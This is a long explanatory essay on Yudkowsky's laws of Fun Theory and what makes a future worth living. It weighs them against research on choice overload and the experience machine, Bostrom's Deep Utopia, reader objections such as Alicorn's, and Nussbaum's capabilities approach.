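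Dean, Ravindran and Stoye argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) that the usual experiments underestimate the effect. Researchers usually count overload only if more people choose nothing from the larger set than from the smaller one. But more people should find something they like in a larger set. About 12% of shoppers who passed the small jam display bought a jam from it. If each jam appealed to people independently, about 40% should have bought one from a display of 24. So an experiment in which 12% bought from each display would count as showing no effect, even though something had put off more than two thirds of the likely buyers. They admit that independence is a strong assumption.

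Dean and colleagues ran an experiment in which people chose between sums written out in words, or took a default. On average, people took the default less often when they saw all 12 sums than when they saw only one or two, so the ordinary comparison would have found no overload. But for 15 of the 78 small sets, they took the default significantly less often than they did with all 12. Someone who prefers a sum in the small set to the default has no reason to switch to the default when more sums appear. The researchers deliberately chose a task likely to overload people, so the experiment shows that other studies may have missed the effect, but it doesn't show how common the effect is.

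This is broadly consistent with law 17, which claims only that more options don't always help. It fits less well with Yudkowsky's explanation that people mourn each option they gave up, which predicts overload almost everywhere. The four conditions describe big decisions better than buying jam. Someone deciding what to do with the next three centuries would find the possibilities hard to compare and might well not know what he wanted. But nobody has tested choices like that.

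Evidence against removing options is also fairly good. In 2008 Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson combined 41 studies and found that giving people choices moderately increased their desire to do a task for its own sake. The effect was strongest when people made two to four choices in a row. Econlib (2004) raised a hard practical question about Schwartz's argument: which choices would you eliminate to make people happier? According to another reader, the philosopher David Schmidtz pointed out that people can feel anxious and confused about a choice without being worse off for having it.

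Yudkowsky's other examples do not depend on the number of options. He recalled an experiment in which people who had refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests, as if resisting had used something up. Psychologists call this ego depletion, but a replication published in 2016, with more than 2,000 people in 23 laboratories, found an effect close to zero. His best example is a computer game with a corridor beside the hard route that leads straight to the goal, with all the rewards, and is always visible out of the corner of your eye. Even if you never use it, the game is less fun. Players recognised this, including one who played *Skyrim* on a hard setting and felt tempted to turn the difficulty down after every difficult fight.

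Helicopters have not spoiled mountain climbing, where people agree on the rules and a helicopter is not always within reach. An easy way out seems to do most harm when it is always available and only a person's own decision stops them from taking it. Shared rules could therefore protect a challenge without removing the easy option, as marathons do by disqualifying runners who take the bus.

One reader asked whom you would trust to remove your choices, and whether they would be justified in doing so without your trust. Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who have not chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents, who know much more than their children and usually want what is best for them. He suggested that a superintelligence might be in a similar position, but did not claim that people are wise enough to know when.

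### Dangerous gifts

In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, superintelligences serve a rich society called the Golden Oecumene and will supply almost anything on request, including changes to the customer's own brain. Yudkowsky replied to the novel in *Devil's Offers* (25 December 2008). According to MinibearRex's (2013) summary of the essay, one failure of resolve in a lifetime can leave someone in such a world permanently addicted or with a badly edited brain. Under Law 18, such temptations are bad even for people who always resist, because they can never relax.

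Yudkowsky once believed that a kind superintelligence should offer people many options and do what they asked. He later decided that he had believed this partly because it was easy to sell. People like to imagine having control, just as some drive across the country because they are afraid to fly, though flying is safer. They likewise imagine that they would turn down every bad offer.

In Law 19, Yudkowsky warned that once people are strong enough to harm themselves without help, stopping them may be too much interference. He proposed that the more dangerous an option is, the harder it should be to obtain. If nobody sold brain editing, and you had to study neuroscience until you could do it yourself, you would probably know by then what could go wrong. For the most dangerous powers, he suggested, an AI might even ban textbooks, so that people had to make the discoveries themselves and learn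 how often their guesses were wrong. Such barriers would be like gravity, which keeps people out of space but isn't considered tyrannical, and which anyone who studies hard enough can overcome by building a rocket.

The weak point of this scheme, as one reader noted, is that being able to recreate a power from scratch may not show much about whether somebody will use it well. Another pointed out that people are not allowed to read the manual that explains the safe method, so they have to learn from their own accidents. Yudkowsky accepted this as fair, since people experimenting on their own brains can do damage, unlike beginners in AI, who fail too completely to cause any. He still wanted a lock that nobody could open without understanding the danger, and suggested making people build an AI without help on a very slow computer.

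Other readers preferred restraints that people place on themselves. Wright's novel includes contracts by which a person appoints a guardian who may use force to keep him away from addictions, so that a decision made in a sensible moment protects him in foolish ones. Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a later one. Could a Christian sign a contract that let his church convert him back if he lost his faith? If not, somebody has already judged which changes of mind are bad, and might as well forbid those directly. The novel's hero is too proud to sign, and Yudkowsky thought it cruel to punish such ordinary foolishness so horribly.

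Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a milder version with a Philippine bank, which offered some customers an account that locked their money until a date or total they chose. About 28% accepted. After a year, savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than among similar customers who weren't offered it. So some people want to restrict themselves, and benefit from it. But most declined, which supports Yudkowsky's worry that the people who most need protection may not ask for it. A compulsory delay would at least cover them. One reader suggested that a dangerous choice should take effect only if the person sticks to it for ten hours without a break.

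### Truths you have not worked out yet

Law 20 applies the same idea to knowledge. Telling people truths they have not yet worked out for themselves does not always help them. Yudkowsky's *Joy in Discovery* (March 2008) retells a story about one of the first physicists to realize that stars burn by fusion. When his girlfriend said how beautifully the stars shone, he told her he was the only man in the world who knew why.

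Yudkowsky had no objection to the joy of discovery, but it bothered him that the joy should depend on nobody else knowing the answer. He saw a good reason why it might, which is that someone who works on a problem for months, failing from every angle, ends up with an understanding that no reader of the solution can match. But people may also value the answer only because they worked so hard for it, or because they found it before everybody else. If being first is what matters, only one person per civilisation can enjoy each discovery, and Newton took away a large part of the fun of physics for everyone after him. Yudkowsky replied that in a large enough universe somebody has always made the discovery already, so either nobody can ever have the joy of discovery, or it depends only on what you yourself don't know.

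This also answers the earlier worry that billions of people would exhaust a single stock of insights, since each person could discover the same things afresh. One reader objected that a neighbour who knows the answer can tell you, while a distant alien cannot. Another had stopped enjoying adventure games because he looked up the solutions online as soon as he got frustrated. Easily available answers are another way to bypass the challenge.

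How much people gain by working things out depends on how much help they get. In 2011 Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined 164 studies of learning. People who had to discover something unaided learned less than people who received direct instruction, but people who discovered it with hints and feedback learned more than those taught in other ways. These results suggest that banning textbooks would hurt learning, but that a teacher can help by sometimes holding back the answer. Some answers should still be given outright. Someone who knows the cure for a disease should share it, for the same reason that Yudkowsky advised accepting a cure for cancer from an alien.

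A good teacher decides what to hold back by watching the pupil, and a superintelligence could do this far better. But it would then be deciding what each person should find out and when, and law 13 was meant to prevent that kind of attention to individual lives. It could ask people first, but "Would you like to know the answer?" is itself a tempting offer. Yudkowsky's stable rules suggest a way around this. If the lock on brain editing, for example, were the same for everyone and everyone knew about it, nobody would be managing anyone in particular, and people could plan around it as they do around gravity. But the lock would be as hard to open for a careful person as for a reckless one, and someone who could never learn neuroscience would have to go without a change that might have helped them.

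## Do these requirements still matter if minds can be redesigned?

Anyone who got past the lock on brain editing could remove the needs that Yudkowsky wrote the laws to meet. People who never tired of anything would not need novelty. People who got no satisfaction from effort would lose nothing when machines took over the work, and people who were perfectly happy alone would not miss one another. On this view, the laws describe how human brains happen to work now, and a future could break nearly all of them and still delight everyone in it.

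Yudkowsky can't defend these requirements by ruling out changes to minds, because his laws 6, 14 and 22 allow some. Law 14 would even let people be changed so that being unnecessary no longer bothers them. If that is acceptable, he needs a reason why people shouldn't also be changed so that idleness or solitude no longer bothers them.

### Peer, the vat and the Super Happies

Greg Egan's Peer, the carver of table legs, has plasticity, the ability to alter his own mind directly, including what he enjoys and what bores him. He has made himself love carving legs, so it doesn't matter to him that the latest one taught him nothing. Yudkowsky remarked in *Complex Novelty* that Peer might as well have given himself pleasure from tic-tac-toe, or from lying on a pillow as a limbless, eyeless blob, and called such a life unworthy of a human-level intelligence. Some readers took Peer's side. One asked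 for respect for the pleasure of making things, whether or not they teach you anything, and pointed out that four legs would make a table. Another was more horrified by the idea of proving theorems for eternity, which reminded him of Sisyphus. Peer would not accept that his life was unworthy, and Yudkowsky's judgment gives him no reason to.

In a 2026 comment on *UtopiaBench*, a LessWrong proposal to rank descriptions of good futures by how good, specific and plausible they are, one commenter argued that the most detailed entries share a mistake. These entries assume that simulated people can be conscious, that machines have solved every practical problem, and that the architects of utopia can alter anyone's "reward circuits" directly. But people value variety and independence, the commenter argued, only because their present circuits make them do so. The commenter concluded that architects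 who can set the reward itself should fix it at the maximum for every mind, apart from a few AI systems that keep the machinery running. The commenter admitted that brains in vats would make a dull story.

This argument undermines itself, because the same circuits make people value pleasure. If that origin discredits the love of variety, it also discredits the love of bliss, which leaves no reason to consider the vats the best outcome. The commenter needs a separate argument that pleasure is the only good thing. Some philosophers hold this view because pleasure seems good from how it feels, but many others reject it. A maximal reward signal may not even be pleasant. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food but still show signs of enjoying sugar, which suggests that wanting and liking are separate systems. Architects who increased wanting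 instead of liking would create minds full of craving.

The Super Happy People are much harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky invented them for *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella published within days of the laws to illustrate points about the nature of morality. In the story, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and believe that goodness consists of doing this. The Super Happies have eliminated their own suffering, and for them sex and conversation are the same activity. Human pain appalls them as much as the eating of children appalls humans, partly because human children suffer before they are old enough to agree to it. They propose that all three species change. Humans would give up pain and embarrassment and come to want to eat babies that are not yet conscious, and the Super Happies would take up art and jokes.

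All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a wiki about fiction, points out that the Super Happies have friends, create new things and make discoveries. They came to the meeting place out of the same curiosity as the humans. They therefore satisfy many of the laws that Peer breaks, without feeling pain, and nobody can reject them for being bored, idle or alone. This doesn't show that such minds are possible, because Yudkowsky could give fictional aliens any combination of traits he liked.

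Readers disagreed about what humanity would lose by accepting the proposal in the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*. One thought that removing pain would take away the basis of moral action and cooperation. Another suggested leaving pain switched off until a person chose to turn it on, which would protect children and still let adults decide. A third held that keeping one's identity matters far more than total happiness. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, the change goes ahead. In the other, the crew blow up a star and kill 15 billion people to keep the Super Happies out. A reader told him that the change had not seemed bad enough to justify this.

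### Change the world before the mind

Yudkowsky addresses the redesign of minds most directly in Law 23 of *31 Laws of Fun*. He advises considering what changes to people's surroundings could do before imagining changes to their minds, and then preferring small mental changes to large ones. He thought tampering with minds was harder and more ethically fraught in every way than tampering with bodies and environments.

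Yudkowsky gave his reasons in two essays from January 2009. In one he argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with all the other parts as they are. People with Williams syndrome, who lack a small piece of chromosome 7, are extremely sociable and often speak very well, but they struggle with simple problems about shapes, and as children they don't have the usual fear of strangers. Yudkowsky followed the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who suggested that the back of their cortex is small while the front is a normal size, so signals from the front dominate. The syndrome suggests that although humans have larger frontal lobes than chimpanzees, people with even larger ones might be unbalanced rather than better. Even if one such change worked, each further one would take the brain farther from the conditions it evolved for. The person making the changes might also not notice if her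 goals shifted only slightly each time.

The other essay, *Changing Emotions*, uses the example of a man who wanted a copy of himself that was female but "otherwise identical". The copy's brain would need new maps of the body and new physical skills, since a judo master would otherwise have to learn to fight again. If she also had a woman's emotions, she might find her memories of being a man alien or even repellent. To remember them as her own, she would need a brain that could work in both ways, which no human has ever had, so this simple-sounding wish would require designing a new kind of mind.

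A reader who had changed sex objected that Yudkowsky had assumed too much about what is hard-wired. In her experience gender identity worked like other social identities, and she compared changing it to changing religion. Others said that people who want to change sex mostly imagine keeping their own minds in a different body. One added that there is no discoverable fact about whether the changed person is still you, so you may as well decide that they are. These are good reasons to think Yudkowsky picked a poor example, but they do less to weaken the general warning, especially about emotions that nobody has ever had.

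But the warning is mostly about danger, and a sufficiently skilful AI could presumably make editing safe. One of Yudkowsky's points would still hold: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." An edit designed to produce contentment will produce it if the edit works, whether or not it was a good idea, so Peer's satisfaction is evidence only that his edit worked. The point also counts against Yudkowsky, because his horror at Peer comes from the brain he happens to have.

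Yudkowsky didn't want to preserve today's emotions forever. He thought nobody would still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. But he thought replacing emotions at random would probably make things worse, so there must be some way to tell good changes from bad ones, and he ended the essay by asking what it was. Egan had imagined this difficulty in his story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", where a man's repaired brain at first likes everything equally, and he then has to set his own tastes by hand with no existing preferences to guide him.

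One proposed remedy was to reverse each change automatically after a year, with no way for the changed person to cancel the reversal. She would return to her old mind with her memories more or less intact and could then judge whether the change was worth repeating. This guards against being trapped, but it leaves the final decision to the old mind. As with the guardianship contracts, Yudkowsky asked why the wishes of a past self should bind the present one.

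### The experience machine

Yudkowsky also had a reply that would apply even if redesigning minds were safe. In a 2007 essay he recalled a talk in which the futurist Gregory Stock predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take one, because the joy was only part of what he valued about discovering things. People can care about what actually happens as well as about their own feelings. For example, a mother would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to her children's deaths, even though she would never regret having taken it, because she cares about what would happen to her children.

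The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. He expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. He then imagined a transformation machine, which would make you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He thought people would still be unsatisfied, because they would object to machines living their lives for them.

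People's refusal to enter the experience machine is weaker evidence than Nozick supposed. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along by mistake and could stay or return to their real lives. When he said nothing about those lives, about 46% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay, and when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. People who cared only about pleasant experiences would have little reason to leave, while most people would leave if they cared above all about reality. De Brigard concluded that status quo bias, a preference for the life one already has, explains much of the usual refusal.

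Later experiments support this. In 2014 Dan Weijers asked people whether a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine should stay in it or leave, and they split almost evenly. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found people much more willing to take an experience pill than to plug into a machine, so some of the reluctance must be about the tank and wires. Even so, about half of De Brigard's students would give up a life they knew for an unknown one because it was real. That is hard to explain unless contact with reality matters to many people.

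This reply works well against the commenter's vats, where people would have no friends and do nothing. It works less well against Peer, who isn't deceived. He knows that he lives in a simulation and that he chose his love of carving, and he really does carve the legs, as far as anyone in his world makes anything. The Super Happies explore the real universe and talk to each other constantly. Rejecting these lives requires a claim about which activities and relationships are worth having, which can't be drawn from the experience machine argument.

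### Bostrom's solved world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* warned of what advanced AI might do. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) instead supposes that people build superintelligence safely, govern it well and use its wealth wisely. Human labour would then be obsolete, and human nature could be altered at will. Bostrom calls this condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, "post-instrumentality". He illustrates the problem with a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure and has to decide what to do with it.

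Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, explains Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could deal with this by teaching people to enjoy conversation, sport, art and nature. Under deep redundancy, people have no practical reason even for what they now do in their spare time. Nobody needs to exercise, because tiny machines condition the body during sleep, and nobody needs to study, because an AI can write knowledge directly into the brain. Bostrom has the same worry about gardening, shopping and even bringing up children, which a robot might do better.

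Redesigning minds threatens the best answer so far to why people should do anything difficult, which was that nobody else can learn the violin for you. Under deep redundancy, technology could give you the skill overnight. Yudkowsky would restrict access to brain editing, while Bostrom takes the technology as given and asks what a person could still live for.

The ability to redesign minds also changes the problem of boredom. Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from living a life that is in fact boring. People could edit away the feeling, but they might still be fascinated by things that don't deserve it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes this as the fear that people would feel happy and full of meaning but be wrong.

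Bostrom makes several distinctions to judge how serious this is, starting with how to measure interest. If it depends on how much someone learns relative to what they already know, he joked, none of his lectures could match the xylophone you were given at age one. If it depends on the absolute level of understanding, an adult does better, and growth need not end in tedium. Like John Martin Fischer in his reply to Williams, he also separates pleasures that run out from ones that can be repeated. Someone might exhaust Shakespeare after some decades, but the 162,330th cup of tea can be as good as an earlier one. That is one more than the number of table legs Peer made, so it looks like a reply to Yudkowsky. Bostrom adds that a life without further growth could resemble a kaleidoscope, with fixed rules and endlessly new patterns.

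Bostrom was unsure whether an immortal would run out of art. If so, Alexander reports, he suggested that people could adjust their standard of interest to notice finer and finer differences. This is harder to defend. A connoisseur who learns to see more in a painting discovers something that was already there, but after enough adjustments he might be thrilled by distinctions as slight as those between two table legs. He would then be in the same position as Peer, though he would have reached it more gradually.

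### The defences in order

Bostrom arranged his case for life in utopia in layers, each for people the previous one would not satisfy. The innermost is pleasure, by which Alexander stresses Bostrom did not mean a drug habit. His utopians might walk through a wood at sunrise with the joy of a new parent and the excitement of a great discovery, then feel something quite different in the afternoon. The next is the quality of experience, which includes the appreciation of beauty and truth by minds far more perceptive than ours. The layer after that is activities done for their own sake.

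Someone who wants a goal as well can have what Bostrom calls artificial purpose, such as playing games and sports or climbing mountains without help. He also described gifts of purpose. In Alexander's version, one person arranges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so the friend has to climb it to spare her. Alexander found this gimmicky and thought a sports tournament that a whole town cares about was a more natural example. The outermost layer is ties to other people and to traditions. For example, if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, no machine can do that for you.

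The book does not go through Yudkowsky's laws one by one, but these defences imply an answer for most of the main conditions.

| Condition in fun theory | Its place in Bostrom's utopia |
|---|---|
| More pleasure, less pain (law 24) | Survives easily, as the innermost layer |
| Fully engaged senses and minds (law 6) | Survives, with greater capacities |
| Novelty (law 4) | People need not feel its absence; real variety is one good among several |
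| Growth and steady improvement (laws 5 and 8) | Optional, since a life that has stopped growing can stay rich |
| Challenge (law 3) | Survives only if people set the challenge for themselves or one another |
| Living by one's own strength (laws 10 and 11) | Optional, since anyone can have strength and skill without effort |
| Needing other people (law 21) | Survives best, as long as people want things from one another in particular |
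| Caring beyond oneself (law 30) | Survives as love and appreciation, but mostly not as rescue |

The last row depends on what makes a life meaningful. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must actually produce something good, and a redundant person can't. Bostrom replied that people could still be virtuous and love the good things around them, and asked why that should not be enough. Hammerton says Bostrom has a plausible theory on which it is enough, but doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but Hammerton objects that he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. Without such an account, Bostrom gives people who doubt that meaning can be traded for pleasure no reason to change their minds.

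Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) likewise notes that Bostrom is cautious about endorsing particular features of a utopia. This caution suits a book that explores what people value, but it makes the layers easier to accept than if he had proposed them as a plan. Bostrom shows that each layer is available but leaves open how good a life with only some of them would be.

Alexander objected to the layers themselves. He argued that weight-lifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If scientists did, a computer could tell each athlete exactly how much she would lift in three years, and the gold medal might go to whoever never missed a training session. If athletes could alter their bodies, cheating would be hard to define. He had similar doubts about religion, since people with enormous intelligence might find out which faith, if any, is true, and prayer would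 mean little to someone who has no unmet needs and can edit out his sins. Predictability is less of a problem for team games, because many small accidents affect the result, and friends who play badly together every week don't much care whether a computer could predict the score.

Alexander most liked an idea that he says Bostrom mentioned only in passing, that there could be zones where utopia does not apply, so that someone who falls into a crevasse on Everest really dies. This is close to Yudkowsky's proposal to keep gods off the playing field, and it would restore the danger that deep redundancy removes. Alexander asked what should happen when a dying climber shouts that she has changed her mind. Always rescuing her would turn the zone into another game, but never doing so would let people die for a feeling they had wanted the week before. He also complained that none of the book's several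 short stories is set in utopia, so readers never see whether the layers make up a life they would recognise as good.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom discusses only humans. Its reviewer considers it a fantasy that people could rule a solved universe while keeping their present biology and desires, and thinks anyone who lives to see such a world will change. This matters most for the outermost layer, which machines cannot take over but people could remove for themselves. Your grandmother's wish gives you something to do only while you care about her wishes, and your friend can give you a purpose only while you want her to be happy. Bostrom's utopians could edit these attachments away, and some would be tempted to, since caring about people is also how they get hurt. They might not approve of such an edit after long reflection.

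## Do the laws leave the contents of the future open?

If people can change as much as Bostrom supposes, a condition that applies to all of them can't depend on flutes, villages or the differences between men and women. Some of Yudkowsky's laws do depend on these things, while others would apply to nearly any creature that learns. So the claim that the laws fix only the form of a good life may be true of only some of them.

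### Sorting the laws

We can sort the laws by asking how each would apply to a mind very unlike ours. Law 4 calls for enough novelty "relative to the speed at which you generalize". A mind that learned ten times as fast would need more novelty, but the law would not have to change. Law 15 is against competing with six billion others, because human ancestors lived in bands of about 50. A species descended from solitary hunters might not need it.

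Law 21, which advises against artificially perfect partners, raises a different difficulty because it depends on a moral judgment. Two people with ordinary human brains could agree about every fact and still disagree about this law, because one thinks a life without human lovers is worse and the other doesn't.

| Law | What it asks for | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good challenges in place of drudgery | The mind's own abilities |
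| 4 | Novelty | How fast the mind learns |
| 5 | Growth that is neither too slow nor too fast | How much the mind can absorb |
| 6 | A world more like the savanna than a windowless office | Human senses and bodies |
| 9 | Improvements that come as surprises | A human taste for surprise |
| 15 | Relief from competing with six billion people | Human feelings about rank |
| 22 | A better match between the sexes | Two sexes whose desires conflict |
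| 13 | Lives that no superior being choreographs | The moral view that people should steer their own lives |
| 18, 19 | No constant temptations, and hard locks on dangerous powers | The moral view that protecting people can justify keeping things from them |
| 21 | No artificially perfect partners | The moral view that people should need one another |

Rewording a law can move it to a different group. In *31 Laws of Fun*, law 6 already allows brains and bodies to change instead of the world. In that form it requires only that minds and surroundings suit each other, which could apply to anyone. Law 15 could become a rule that nobody should face more rivals than their emotions can bear.

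But a more general law rules out less. A man who had altered himself to find a windowless office enthralling would satisfy the general version of law 6. Even law 4 has this problem. Its stated reason is that without enough novelty "you'll get bored", but Peer is not bored with his table legs. To exclude Peer, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that people should keep learning whether or not they would miss learning, which is as much a moral commitment as law 21.

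### Alicorn's objections

In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012), a LessWrong contributor, picked out the laws she would not want to live under. She didn't offer a better list because she doubted that any list could satisfy everyone. She argued that laws everybody must obey forever have to be beyond criticism, because otherwise some people will have to choose between unwanted changes to their minds and a world that is subtly wrong for them.

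She replied to law 9, on pleasant surprises, with a scream in capital letters. She explained in the comments that she looks up plots when the suspense bothers her, and that she once left the room during a television show to read what a friend wouldn't tell her. Finding unexpected blueberries at a farmers' market bothers her less, because she could have found out beforehand what was there. She objected mainly to other people keeping information from her. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, agreed that the world already contains enough surprises, and said that a powerful being who added more would be treating him like a pet cat.

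She disliked law 20, on holding back truths, for the same reason. She often wants people to tell her things, and once somebody else knows the answer, her not knowing it is "something of a fake problem". A commenter compared curable ignorance to curable illness, which nobody would leave untreated so that people could appreciate health later.

She also rejected having to earn access to things. Law 10 presents whittling your own flute as admirable, and she asked what would happen if she wanted to play the flute now and had scheduled whittling for "century seventeen". She thought the law left out what people can do for one another, since our ancestors also ate food that others had hunted and listened to music that others played. Challenges created by removing the easy way reminded her of busywork at school. She planned to make her own butter some day, but was glad she didn't have to every time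 she wanted scrambled eggs.

She thought law 6 mistook evolution for a generous designer. Our ancestors managed to survive on the savanna, but she wanted a home designed for her to thrive in, perhaps a park in a mild climate or a very good house. Law 8 also puzzled her. She saw no reason why an already wonderful life must keep improving, since a life that became tedious would not be staying at the same level. Law 23, which recommends changing the environment before changing minds, seemed to contradict law 22, which nudges men and women towards each other. In three minutes she thought of several things to try before changing minds, including perfect contraception, complete privacy and better information about sex.

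Her most general objection was that people in a eutopia who can't have something they want will know somebody is to blame, because somebody believed in a law of fun and built it into an AI. She could accept a eutopia that frightened people, but one that disappointed them sounded "terribly sad" to her.

### Can the laws bend for individuals?

One reader told Alicorn that her hatred of surprises made her an anomaly. Another, AdeleneDawner, replied that people who are unusual in some way are not rare. A rough calculation supports her. If each of the 23 laws about the imagined world suited 95% of people, and disliking one law didn't make anyone likelier to dislike another, about 69% of people would dislike at least one. Dislikes probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but even if most of the laws suited most people, many people could still be unhappy with the set as a whole.

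Robert Miles defended law 6 by noting that it only compares the savanna with a windowless office. The best surroundings might resemble neither, so long as they engage the body and senses in ways an office doesn't. Alicorn replied that offices have air conditioning. Another reader observed that "more like X than Y" is informative only to people who already agree on which differences between X and Y matter. Yudkowsky's law is vague enough to allow Alicorn's park, but readers have to know which features of the savanna he meant.

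Vladimir Nesov objected to the whole exercise, writing that the essays train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias and were never meant as rules for an AI to enforce. He said an AI should be given a way of working out what the rules should be, rather than the rules themselves. This fits Yudkowsky's stated plans and removes the threat of somebody programming an AI to enforce law 9 everywhere. It also means that the laws don't settle anything by themselves, because the AI's conclusions could override any of them.

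The most useful suggestion, from Will Sawin, was that the rules can be adapted to each person without that person choosing them. Someone who only wants to play the flute would get a flute at the start, and all her further rewards would come from playing it. Someone who likes making instruments would start with a knife. Each would still have something to work for, and neither could skip the work by asking.

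This answers the complaint about the flute, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's proposal of stable rules that are the same for everyone. Adapting rules to each person requires something that studies her and decides what she should have to earn. A single public rule might work, such as one that gives everybody the basic tools for whatever they care about most, but somebody would still have to judge what each person cares about most. Another commenter, Pavitra, noted that local rules need a higher rule for choosing them. Under laws 17 and 18, letting users choose for themselves is not necessarily right.

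Bugmaster suggested, and Alicorn agreed, that a utopia should let people limit their own abilities temporarily but should never impose limits. For example, you could switch off your ability to fly to climb a mountain, and switch it back on whenever you liked. Three days after Alicorn's post, *A free Utopia* went further by proposing four rules, mainly against harming people, damaging their property or restricting their freedom, and claimed that these rules remove the need for fun theory. Alicorn refused any association with the post, and said it misunderstood everything written on the site about why fun theory is needed. She wanted to reject some laws and still have a theory of what makes a future good.

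### Opportunities instead of requirements

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum has tried to solve a similar problem in politics: how to give an account of what people need that has enough content to condemn a bad society but still suits people with very different religions and ways of life. In *Aristotelian Social Democracy* (1990), she argued that governments should aim to develop their citizens' capabilities. Her argument rests on an account of human good that she called "thick" and "vague". It is thick because it covers every main part of a human life, and vague because it describes each part only in outline. González Esteban's *Una lectura actualizada de la ética aristotélica* (2007) presents this account as a renewal of Aristotle's ethics.

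Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, distinguishes capabilities, which are what a person is really able to do or be, from functionings, which are what she actually does or is. She borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving are equally short of food, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee capabilities and leave functionings to the people concerned. The Amish, for instance, think it wrong to take part in politics, so a duty to vote would violate their religion, but they support other people's right to vote.

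In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) lists ten capabilities. People should be able to live a life of normal length, have good health and be secure against violence. They should be able to use their senses and imagination, love and grieve, plan their own lives and live with others as equals. The other three are concern for other species, play, and control over one's surroundings through politics, property and work. She keeps the wording general so that each nation can fill in the details, and she expects to revise the list.

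Several of these resemble laws of fun, and the laws can borrow the same distinction.

| Law | As a requirement | As an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Life keeps getting better | Anyone can go on improving, or stop |
| 9 | People don't know exactly what is coming | Anyone can ask not to know |
| 10 | People do things by their own strength | Anyone can learn to make a flute, or accept one |
| 21 | People need one another | Anyone can find people who want their company |

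Most of Alicorn's objections to these laws disappear in the right-hand column, because nobody would keep anything from her. Peer's case changes too, because with a whole library available to him he resembles the man who fasts, and a law that protects only opportunities would let him carve table legs. But he could alter himself never to want anything else, and he would then keep the library without any chance of using it. Nussbaum lists selling one's organs and taking hard drugs among the choices that may destroy capabilities, and says that people can reasonably disagree about whether to allow them.

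The restatement fails for some laws. Laws 17 and 18 concern options that do harm just by being available, like the corridor beside the hard route in a computer game. The same place can't offer both a challenge with no way round it and a way round it. Nussbaum criticised Sen for treating freedom as good in general when freedoms conflict like this. A company's freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy clean air, so a just society has to decide which freedoms are central and which are trivial or bad. She thought the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet was trivial. Ranking Alicorn's easy way out against another person's real challenge would be the same kind of decision, and Bugmaster's ban on imposed limits doesn't settle which matters more.

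Law 21 has a separate problem because loving another person, unlike learning to whittle a flute, depends on someone else being willing. If almost everyone accepted artificial partners, the few who wanted human ones would lose the opportunity. A society could protect that opportunity by discouraging artificial partners, which would limit the people who prefer them, or by helping the others meet each other. Helping them meet is kinder, but it works only while enough people still want human partners.

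Even Nussbaum doesn't rely on opportunity alone. She writes that capabilities would be pointless if people never used them and "slept all through life". She also lets governments require that children be educated, because they will need education to make choices as adults, and says that a government must treat people with respect even if they would rather sell that treatment for a penny. Johnson, in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities*, argues that her list already favours a liberal view of life over others. One criticism there concerns "predisposing functionings". The worry is understandable, since a society that builds excellent workshops for making flutes will have more flute makers than one that merely allows flute making.

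Nussbaum was also describing a minimum that a just society must meet, and she deliberately gave no full account of the best life. Yudkowsky wanted to know what would make a life very good. A fun theory made only of opportunities would leave part of his question unanswered, because even if everyone had the chance of a splendid life, it would give no way to judge whether anyone was living one.

### Shock as a safeguard

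Yudkowsky knew that he might mistake his own tastes for conditions on every good future. In *Eutopia is Scary* (12 January 2009), he imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin into the early 21st century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but parts of it would amaze, disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky concluded that a much better future would upset us too, because it was better rather than because it had some hidden flaw.

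Laws 25 to 28 turn this into advice. An author shouldn't be afraid of a loud eutopia that "might wake up the neighbors". If the inhabitants have no spontaneous gaiety, the story has a deeper problem that the state can't fix by hiring a few clowns. The author should try to conceive of a better world where he would at first feel shocked and out of place, not one that merely confirms the ideals he started with.

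Yudkowsky had tried this in a story. He included every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him, but never deliberately made the world worse. He loved science as public knowledge, so in the story people got rid of textbooks and considered it rude to discuss science in public, as we consider it rude to reveal how a film ends. The resulting world attracted him more than any of his serious proposals, which he had designed to look safe and voluntary, with "clearly lighted exit signs". He began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks was a good idea. He never managed to imagine a second world that shocked him as much.

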